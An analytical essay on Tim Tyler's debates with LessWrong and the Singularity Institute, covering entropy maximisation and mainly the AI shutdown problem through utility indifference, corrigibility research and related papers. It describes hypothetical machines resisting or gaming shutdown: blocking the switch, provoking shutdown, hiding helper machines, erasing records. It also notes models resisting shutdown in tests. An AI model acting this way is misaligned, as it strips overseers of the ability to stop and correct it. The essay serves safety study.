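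Agents can therefore form a convention without a leader, but agreeing on a name falls far short of a cultural explosion. Human culture accumulates, with each generation starting with better tools than the last. The agents had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they did not build a culture from nothing. Tyler's research advice now looks mistaken, because the leading laboratories first made individual models far more capable and then put them to work in teams.

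### What nature maximises

Tyler thought it dangerous to make machine successors depend on humans, and illustrated this with a scene from *Superman II* in which General Zod exploits Superman's concern for people. He added that humans are poor space travellers, so machines that insisted on keeping them around might stay on Earth, where a large meteorite could hit them. He also thought such machines would be at a disadvantage if they met an alien civilisation without such attachments. Tyler called departures from the most fundamental goal "moral contaminants", a phrase he took from another writer, Richard Hollerith.

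This handicap may be small. Ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each, a generous allowance, would need 10¹⁴ watts. The Sun produces about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a civilisation that could collect most of its output would use less than a trillionth of it to support them. A machine could also keep people on Earth and send probes elsewhere. The Superman problem is harder to solve, since an enemy could threaten the people however little energy they used. And a machine whose goal was to fill the galaxy with happy humans would need much more energy to support them.

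Tyler's argument also needs a standard from which human values depart. In his 1995 book *River Out of Eden*, Richard Dawkins asked what living things would seem to maximise if an engineer had designed them, and answered "DNA survival". In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler answered instead that they maximise the production of entropy, which is roughly the degree to which energy has spread out and can no longer do work.

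When an amount of heat *Q* passes from something hot to something cold, entropy rises by

Δ*S* = *Q* / *T*(cold) − *Q* / *T*(hot),

with temperatures in kelvins. As a simplified example, one joule that leaves the Sun's surface at 6,000 K and eventually leaves Earth at 288 K produces 1/288 − 1/6,000, or about 0.0033 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system doesn't fall. It doesn't say how fast entropy rises. The principle of maximum entropy production (MEP) adds that some systems tend to produce it as fast as their constraints allow.

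Tyler traced the application to life back to Alfred Lotka in 1922, and took the mechanism from the physicist Roderick Dewar. There are many more disordered arrangements of matter than ordered ones, so a system that changes at random will probably become more disordered. Dewar's mechanism involves no foresight, but Tyler acknowledged that living things store fat and anticipate shortages. He still preferred entropy to DNA survival because it explained "roughly the same things" and also applied to flames and crystals.

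His example that life made Earth better than the Moon at degrading sunlight is shaky. The Moon absorbs nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it, and Earth only about seven-tenths. Earth gives off its heat at a lower and steadier temperature, which produces more entropy per joule, but air and oceans would do much of that without life.

### The argument about boredom

Tyler argued for these ideas in a long dispute under Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom*, a January 2009 essay. Yudkowsky held that the future would lose most of its value if it lost boredom, and said the same of sympathy and consciousness. People, he argued, want a steady supply of new things to learn for the sake of learning them. A machine that only wanted paperclips would explore only to find better ways of making them. As it found fewer improvements, it would think less and repeat the best method it had found indefinitely.

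Tyler answered that boredom is useful to almost any agent, because repeatedly searching the same place is inefficient, so designers wouldn't need to build it in. He argued that Yudkowsky's machine stopped exploring only because it had run out of things to find.

An invented example shows where Tyler and Yudkowsky were each right. A machine makes 10 paperclips a day. It can spend a day on research instead, with a 5% chance of finding a method that makes 11 a day from then on. Research means 10 fewer paperclips that day and adds an average of 0.05 for each remaining day, so it raises the expected total only if more than 200 days remain. With 1,000 days left, the machine explores even though nobody gave it a taste for novelty, as Tyler said. With 100 days left, it keeps using the old method until the end. If the chance of success falls to 0.1%, research is worthwhile only with more than 10,000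 days left. A person with the kind of boredom Yudkowsky described would still want something new. In another thread, Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration produces nothing like human boredom, and asked readers to vote Tyler's comment down.

Tyler then compared a paperclip-making civilisation with the existing one, which he said maximises entropy, and found entropy "hardly" more interesting. Shulman thought entropy maximisation explained very little. Nearly any activity raises entropy, so calling entropy life's goal was like saying that falling objects value being close to large masses. He asked whether Earth really produced much more entropy than lifeless Venus. He added that grazing animals lower entropy production in the short run by eating plants that would otherwise capture sunlight. The principle also couldn't predict, he said, whether humanity's successors would use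 up the solar system's resources quickly or ration them to get more computation or longer lives.

Tyler replied that organisms eventually consume their stockpiles. He said herbivores had extended life's reach and ultimately led to oil drilling, international flights and nuclear power. He called MEP a statistical principle that, like natural selection, could clarify a question without making it trivial.

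Shulman had the stronger argument. If grazing counts in favour of the principle because the grazers' descendants drilled for oil, almost any observation can count in its favour. Natural selection also needs details before it predicts anything, but biologists can check its predictions by counting how many offspring an animal leaves. Another commenter objected to the physics itself, saying that Dewar's derivation relied on special constraints and that its version of entropy had no clear link to the usual one in systems far from equilibrium. Tyler put most such controversy down to ignorance.

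### From what happens to what should happen

Another objection, from a commenter called Ghatanathoah, was that even if life does tend to maximise entropy, nobody has a reason to want that. People build a fusion reactor for cheap energy, and the entropy is a side effect. Tyler answered that human brains were not the only things steering civilisation, since companies, markets and machines optimise too. Ghatanathoah then asked whether Tyler would accept an offer from aliens to blow up a star, which would create vast amounts of entropy, if someone tortured some children to death for them.

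Tyler said explosions are usually a poor way to maximise entropy, because they tend to destroy living things that would produce more of it over time. Ghatanathoah changed the example so that the star was far from any life, and asked again. Tyler did not answer directly, and other readers noticed. He eventually said he had only been describing how such systems behave. He meant to show that a process with a simple target can produce great complexity.

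This defence fits Tyler's predictions that machines will displace DNA and dissipate a lot of energy, which involve no value judgement. But he also made value judgements, warning that human-centred goals might "permanently mess up our civilization's values" and calling a civilisation with the wrong kind of boredom "screwed-up". His disagreement with Ghatanathoah was over what the new minds would care about. Ghatanathoah had no objection to replacing carbon with silicon.

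Tyler's case is stronger as conditional advice that people who want their civilisation to outlast its rivals should avoid giving it serious handicaps. This advice doesn't rely on nature's purposes, and someone who cares about human values can accept it. But it doesn't follow that they should give up those values to win, because they might not think a civilisation without those values is worth preserving. MEP is also hard to defend as a guide. If superintelligent machines can have almost any goal, as Tyler believed, nature doesn't force them to maximise entropy, and nobody would need to recommend it if nature did.

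Effective accelerationism, a later movement in favour of rapid technological progress, makes a similar appeal to thermodynamics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes how its supporters cite the physicist Jeremy England and speak of following the "will of the universe" towards civilisations that extract ever more energy. The essay accepts England's mathematics but argues that it does little to predict where life will arise, since Mercury dissipates roughly as much solar energy as Earth and has no life.

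## Whether Friendly AI was needed and whether the Institute should build it

### A machine that accepts the off switch

In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tyler argued that a project that insisted on giving its machine human values at the first attempt would probably lose to less choosy projects. He considered letting people update a machine's goals over time, as with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose later orders override earlier ones. But a machine with goals has reasons to prevent anyone from changing them. So he took on the simpler problem of how to build a machine that stops on request or at a set time. If people can stop a machine that misbehaves, they can probably reprogram it and start it again.

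His solution was for the designers to choose the utility of being off and keep it equal, at all times, to the expected utility of staying on. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to a machine and being off is worth 0. The machine loses 100 if someone switches it off, so it resists. If being off is also worth 100, it gains nothing by resisting. If it later discovers a richer seam of gold, so that staying on is worth 500, the value of being off has to rise to 500 too.

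This technique is now called utility indifference. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) credits it to Stuart Armstrong in 2010, but Tyler's essay is undated, so it isn't clear who thought of it first. The same paper identifies a flaw in the simplest version. Suppose a machine's expected utility is 100 if nobody interferes, but by the time someone is standing at the switch, staying on would bring it only 60. If the designers set the reward for shutting down at 60, the machine still does better by keeping people away from the switch. The reward needs to match the utility the machine would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether. Tyler's wording fits the flawed version at least as well as the corrected one.

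Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that the payment can err in either direction. Suppose, to simplify their model, that a machine's work is worth 100, there is an even chance that its programmers will press the button, and *c* is the payment for shutting down. Leaving the button alone is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *c*.

The machine can give up 5 to make sure that nobody presses the button, which leaves it with 95, and it does this if *c* is below 90. It can also give up 5 to make sure that somebody does press it, which leaves it with *c* − 5, and it does this if *c* is above 110. For example, it might misbehave on purpose to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. It leaves the button alone only if *c* is between 90 and 110. If it could interfere without giving anything up, the only safe value of *c* would be exactly 100.

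Even a machine that is perfectly indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep its switch working. If the wire to the switch corrodes and repairing it would lower the machine's score from 100 to 99, the machine does better by ignoring it, whether or not anyone ever uses the switch. *Human Control* (2023) lists among the technique's failures that such machines need not preserve equipment they would use only for shutting down, or avoid building other machines that do not shut down when told to.

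### Doubts, minions and the meaning of "off"

Omohundro had raised a different objection in a talk, crediting it to Shulman. As Tyler retold it, a machine can never be quite sure that it is right to switch itself off, and a mistake would be so bad that even a small doubt keeps it running. For example, if stopping correctly gains the machine 10, stopping by mistake loses it 1,000,000, and it puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about 100. That outweighs the gain of 10, so the machine stays on.

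Tyler called this analysis sloppy. He argued that the loss of a million exists only because the designers put it there, and that if being off is always worth as much as being on, the machine loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown. He also thought that a well-built machine would require good evidence before acting on a doubt. The first part of his answer works if the value of being off is set correctly.

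His next answer is weaker. Omohundro had worried that a machine might prefer to believe it was in a pleasant simulation, like Cypher in *The Matrix*. Tyler suggested that designers could make being off worth more to the machine than concluding that the world was an illusion. But that removes the balance between being on and being off, and a machine that does better when it is off has a reason to get itself switched off, as in the example with *c* above 110.

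Tyler conceded several other problems. A machine may build other machines or hire people, so after switching it off, its owners could face "an army of its minions and hired help" still trying to finish the job. It may spread its work around deliberately, as a defence against an attack on its headquarters. "Off" is also hard to define. A machine that must take no action after a certain date might make sure of this by destroying itself, in Tyler's example with a nuclear bomb.

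A switch-off date also creates a dilemma. If the machine cares about the world after that date, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage it. If it cares about nothing after, say, 2100, it can leave all its pollution to be dealt with in 2101. Tyler compared this to a theory of ageing in which harmful genes survive because they act late in life, when natural selection acts only weakly against them. The dilemma is weaker if the machine can't tell when its owners will switch it off.

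As remedies, Tyler proposed a quiet period before shutdown, in which the machine would score well only by not doing what it used to do, and so would have a reason to call off its helpers. He thought the machine should count the machines it has built as parts of its own body, and keep track of its subcontractors so that it can tell them to stop. He also thought designers should specify "off" in laborious detail, and owners should stop the machine regularly to inspect it. He expected these steps to leave some risk but to be "pretty effective".

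When Tyler put the proposal to LessWrong, one commenter replied that it sounded very complicated. The commenter asked whether the machine's minions would include every piece of code it wrote, or ideas it had planted in people's heads. The commenter also warned that if the machine knew its goals were about to change, it might erase its records of the minions to avoid recalling them. Tyler answered that its goals would not change. It would have a single utility function that had always valued a gradual shutdown, so hiding its minions would count as failing to stop. He admitted that stopping wasn't simple, but added, "if we can make machines do anything, we can make them do that."

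That deals with the erased records but makes a lot depend on how stopping is defined. Soares and colleagues distrusted this whole approach because they expected a machine with a reason to get around its designers to look for a method they hadn't forbidden. They compared the approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted a machine that never had such a reason, which is also what Tyler's indifference was meant to achieve, though his list of remedies shows how much indifference leaves unsolved.

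The plan also has a weakness in that it relies on people to switch the machine off. Tyler expected less careful projects to win because care takes time. But switching off a useful machine for inspection also takes time, and he acknowledged that owners would be strongly tempted to leave it running. A switch is still much easier to make than a full account of human values, so hurried builders are more likely to include one. Regular inspection also suits the gradual takeoff that Tyler expected, but it would help little if a machine went from harmless to unstoppable between inspections.

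### Later work on the shutdown problem

The Institute eventually took up the problem itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced "a new problem area in Friendly AI research", which it called corrigibility: a machine's willingness to let its makers correct it. The paper was *Corrigibility*, and Yudkowsky was one of its authors. It started from a premise much like Tyler's, that programmers were increasingly unlikely to specify complex goals perfectly on the first try. It asked for a utility function under which a machine

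- shuts down when someone presses the button;
- does not prevent the pressing;
- does not cause it;
- builds only machines that also obey the button;
- otherwise gets on with its work.

Soares and colleagues knew of no function that did all five and called the problem "wide-open", whereas Tyler had called it "reasonably tractable". He identified the right problem years before the Institute published on it but underestimated its difficulty.

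In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems showing that the trouble extends to a much wider class of agents than those that maximise expected utility. Roughly, an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to control the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. Thornley also noted that indifference is fragile, because the slightest improvement to one of two equally valued options creates a preference for it. If an agent values being on and being off equally, adding a single coin to either option makes the agent prefer it.

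One approach is to make an agent care about how well it uses its time but not how much time it has. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to do this in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to lengthen the game. The agents collected coins efficiently but chose at random between a short game and a long one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objected that this makes agents give up a lot of reward. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one, choosing each half the time earns it an average of 50.5, while an ordinary agent takes the 100.

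Thorstad, also a philosopher, is closer to Tyler's view that the problem is manageable. Thornley's first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop, but an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a machine values carrying on at 100 if all goes well, but sees a 1% chance of a disaster that it rates at −1,000. Carrying on is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. If the request convinces it that the chance of disaster is 20%, carrying on is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and a machine that rates being off at 0 will stop. However, this argument requires a machine that already counts human disasters as bad. Tyler's gold-mining machine does not, so it would learn from the request only that someone was about to interrupt its mining. Some current models have resisted shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions have usually reduced or removed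 the behaviour.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five conditions in *Corrigibility*, and extends the method to machines built by other machines. The formal problem therefore looks less hopeless than it did in 2015. Applying the method still requires control over a machine's goal, which Tyler assumed for the sake of argument.

Others have proposed designing machines to prefer being off. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, defended machines whose goal is to be shut down, and argued that the risk of their manipulating people into shutting them down doesn't defeat the proposal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, put such a machine inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak. A machine that can't escape it pursues its second-best goal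 of being helpful, while one with dangerous abilities breaks out, reaches the switch and turns itself off.

Conitzer's worries are very similar to Tyler's. The machine might create other AIs to make sure it stays off, or shut itself down by blowing up the world. Its owners might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and turning the machine back on, which would defeat the purpose.

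### Tyler's charges against the Institute

Tyler never claimed that a stop button would solve everything. When a LessWrong commenter objected that one was "not remotely sufficient", he agreed that it would not protect against a machine built by "a power-crazed dictator". Many of his complaints about the Institute concerned what people, including those at the Institute, would do with machines.

In one LessWrong thread, Tyler told the Institute's supporters that he was not on their side, and that although he got some value from the Institute, its overall effect seemed to be negative. He disliked its "end of the world" propaganda, which looked to him like "a crude funding move" that worked on people as an exaggerated stimulus works on an animal, or at best like noise from doom enthusiasts who had banded together. Another of his comments consists only of a claim he attributed to Anna Salamon,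 who had co-written an introduction to the Institute's views, that every dollar donated saves eight lives.

A group that raises money by warning of disaster has a motive to exaggerate, so outsiders should check its arguments carefully. But the motive doesn't make the arguments wrong, and Tyler didn't show that people at the Institute claimed more than they believed.

He also called developing AI in secret "a pretty dubious plan", said that the precautionary principle "sucks", and objected to what he described as a plan for "unilaterally taking over the world". The last charge had some merit, because the Institute wanted a Friendly AI project to finish first, and the first superintelligence might well be able to decide everyone's future. But Tyler expected a single winner, reliant on secrecy, no matter who built it. If he was right, the Institute's plan was no more unilateral than its rivals'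 would turn out to be, and the Institute had at least said what it wanted the machine to do. His stronger complaint was that other researchers seemed to see the Institute as a competitor that did not share their values, which would make them harder to persuade to be careful.

### Misuse, extinction and "UnFriendly" neighbours

As timtyler, he also argued that people competing with one another, using machines as tools, were far more likely to kill people than a runaway superintelligence was, though arguably less likely to kill everybody. He thought that MIRI concentrated on the "killing everybody" case because it regarded that as so much worse, and that laymen might find it crazy to treat the loss of 99% of humanity as acceptable by comparison.

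Someone can share MIRI's priorities without finding that acceptable, as two invented risks in a world of eight billion people show. A war fought with AI weapons has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 1% of people, or 40 million on average. A runaway machine has a 1% chance of happening and would kill everyone, or 80 million on average. The war is 50 times as likely, but the runaway has the higher expected toll, even before counting the future generations who would never be born. If the chance of a runaway were 0.1%, its expected toll among people alive today would be 8 million, lower than the war's. So being "more likely to kill people" doesn't settle which risk deserves more attention. Tyler needed to show that the chance of a runaway was very small, but he mostly didn't try to quantify it.

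Tyler's broadest argument was that humans had thrived for millions of years alongside "UnFriendly" peers and "UnFriendly" institutions, so Friendliness was evidently not necessary for human flourishing. No neighbour, company or government has goals that anyone has proved good for humanity. When someone suggested that being Friendly would help an agent achieve very few goals, he pointed to Peter Kropotkin and Lynn Margulis, who had written about mutual aid and symbiosis in nature. He also saw a long trend towards cooperation and peacefulness, and thought it should be weighed against the trend towards more destructive weapons.

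But people cooperate with unfriendly neighbours partly because they need them or fear them. Companies need customers and workers, and governments need taxpayers. A superintelligence with its own factories might not need anyone. A closer comparison is with species that have lived beside a much more capable competitor, and many of those are extinct. Tyler knew this, since in the same discussion he observed that evolution could continue while particular species failed, and linked to his own forecast of a future in which humans "play a pretty insignificant role". That forecast makes it hard to be reassured by him about human flourishing.

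A commenter also objected that past survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because only survivors are around to examine the record. Humanity would see an unbroken run of survival even if it had come through by luck. Tyler replied that researchers can correct for this by looking at smaller disasters that our ancestors lived through, the fate of other species, and genetic traces of times when the human population nearly collapsed. He argued that if someone claims humanity has escaped a thousand asteroid strikes by luck, it is simpler to suppose that the asteroids were never there. This reply is reasonable for asteroids but has little bearing on superintelligence, which has no past record to examine.

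### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, another sympathetic reader, concluded that the Institute might be doing harm. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained in 2012 why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend donating to the Institute. Like Tyler, he noted that machines were already overtaking people in one domain after another, and doubted the "discrete jump" on which the Institute's work depended. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical.

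The two also agreed about the danger of having only one attempt. Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had built what it believed was a Friendly AI, with a proof checked by 100 of the world's best-qualified people. Karnofsky estimated that switching it on would still lead to disaster more than 90% of the time, because complex plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way. Tyler proposed a machine that people could stop and correct, while Karnofsky proposed a "tool" that would work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but lets the user decide whether to drive. Companies have since set out to build agents as well as tools, so the ability to stop a machine remains relevant.

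Karnofsky examined the Institute's record as an organisation in much more depth than Tyler. The Institute had few impressive endorsements and had seldom tested itself against outside standards. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. Yet Karnofsky thought reducing the risk of extinction was a promising cause for donors. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing.

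### How LessWrong received Tyler

Tyler got a rougher reception. Yudkowsky asked readers to vote Tyler's comments down, and defended this as "a good deal less disruptive than an outright ban". Someone with ten years' experience running forums replied that if anybody else asked for votes, people would call it gaming the system.

Another commenter admitted taking much longer than necessary to move Tyler from the "troll" category to the "contrarian" one, because Tyler had repeated the same criticisms without acknowledging the answers and so looked like a crank to a reader who disagreed. An incisive remark from Tyler on an unrelated subject changed the commenter's mind.

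Tyler asked for an example of something he should have changed his mind about. The commenter couldn't find one in a quick search, but recalled several related claims that new technology merely continued evolution and so could not threaten human existence. The commenter said Tyler had stated these claims repeatedly but never argued for them at length. Tyler answered that he had written a whole book about it, and linked to several essays. The commenter conceded the point but still thought Tyler trusted his evolutionary patterns too much. Both had a case, since the arguments existed but a reader who saw only the individual assertions in the comments had no way of knowing that.

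Another commenter thought Tyler kept making factual claims that sounded political. Most people dismissed the Institute's warnings, the commenter argued, so its supporters took a prediction that doom was unlikely as an attempt to marginalize them further, and voted it down. Tyler suggested that a plan to take over the world might be hard to discuss without sounding political.

The community did worry about how it treated its critics. In April 2012 Wei Dai, a prominent contributor, started a thread asking how to get "more and better" contrarians, fearing that the site drove away critics who were overconfident but sometimes right. One participant proposed asking Shulman for the best arguments against the site's usual positions, and Muehlhauser agreed that Shulman's arguments would be far better than anything outside critics were likely to offer. Dai had reason to be less sure, as one of the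 site's most valued critics who reported becoming less critical while moving closer to the Institute's inner circle.
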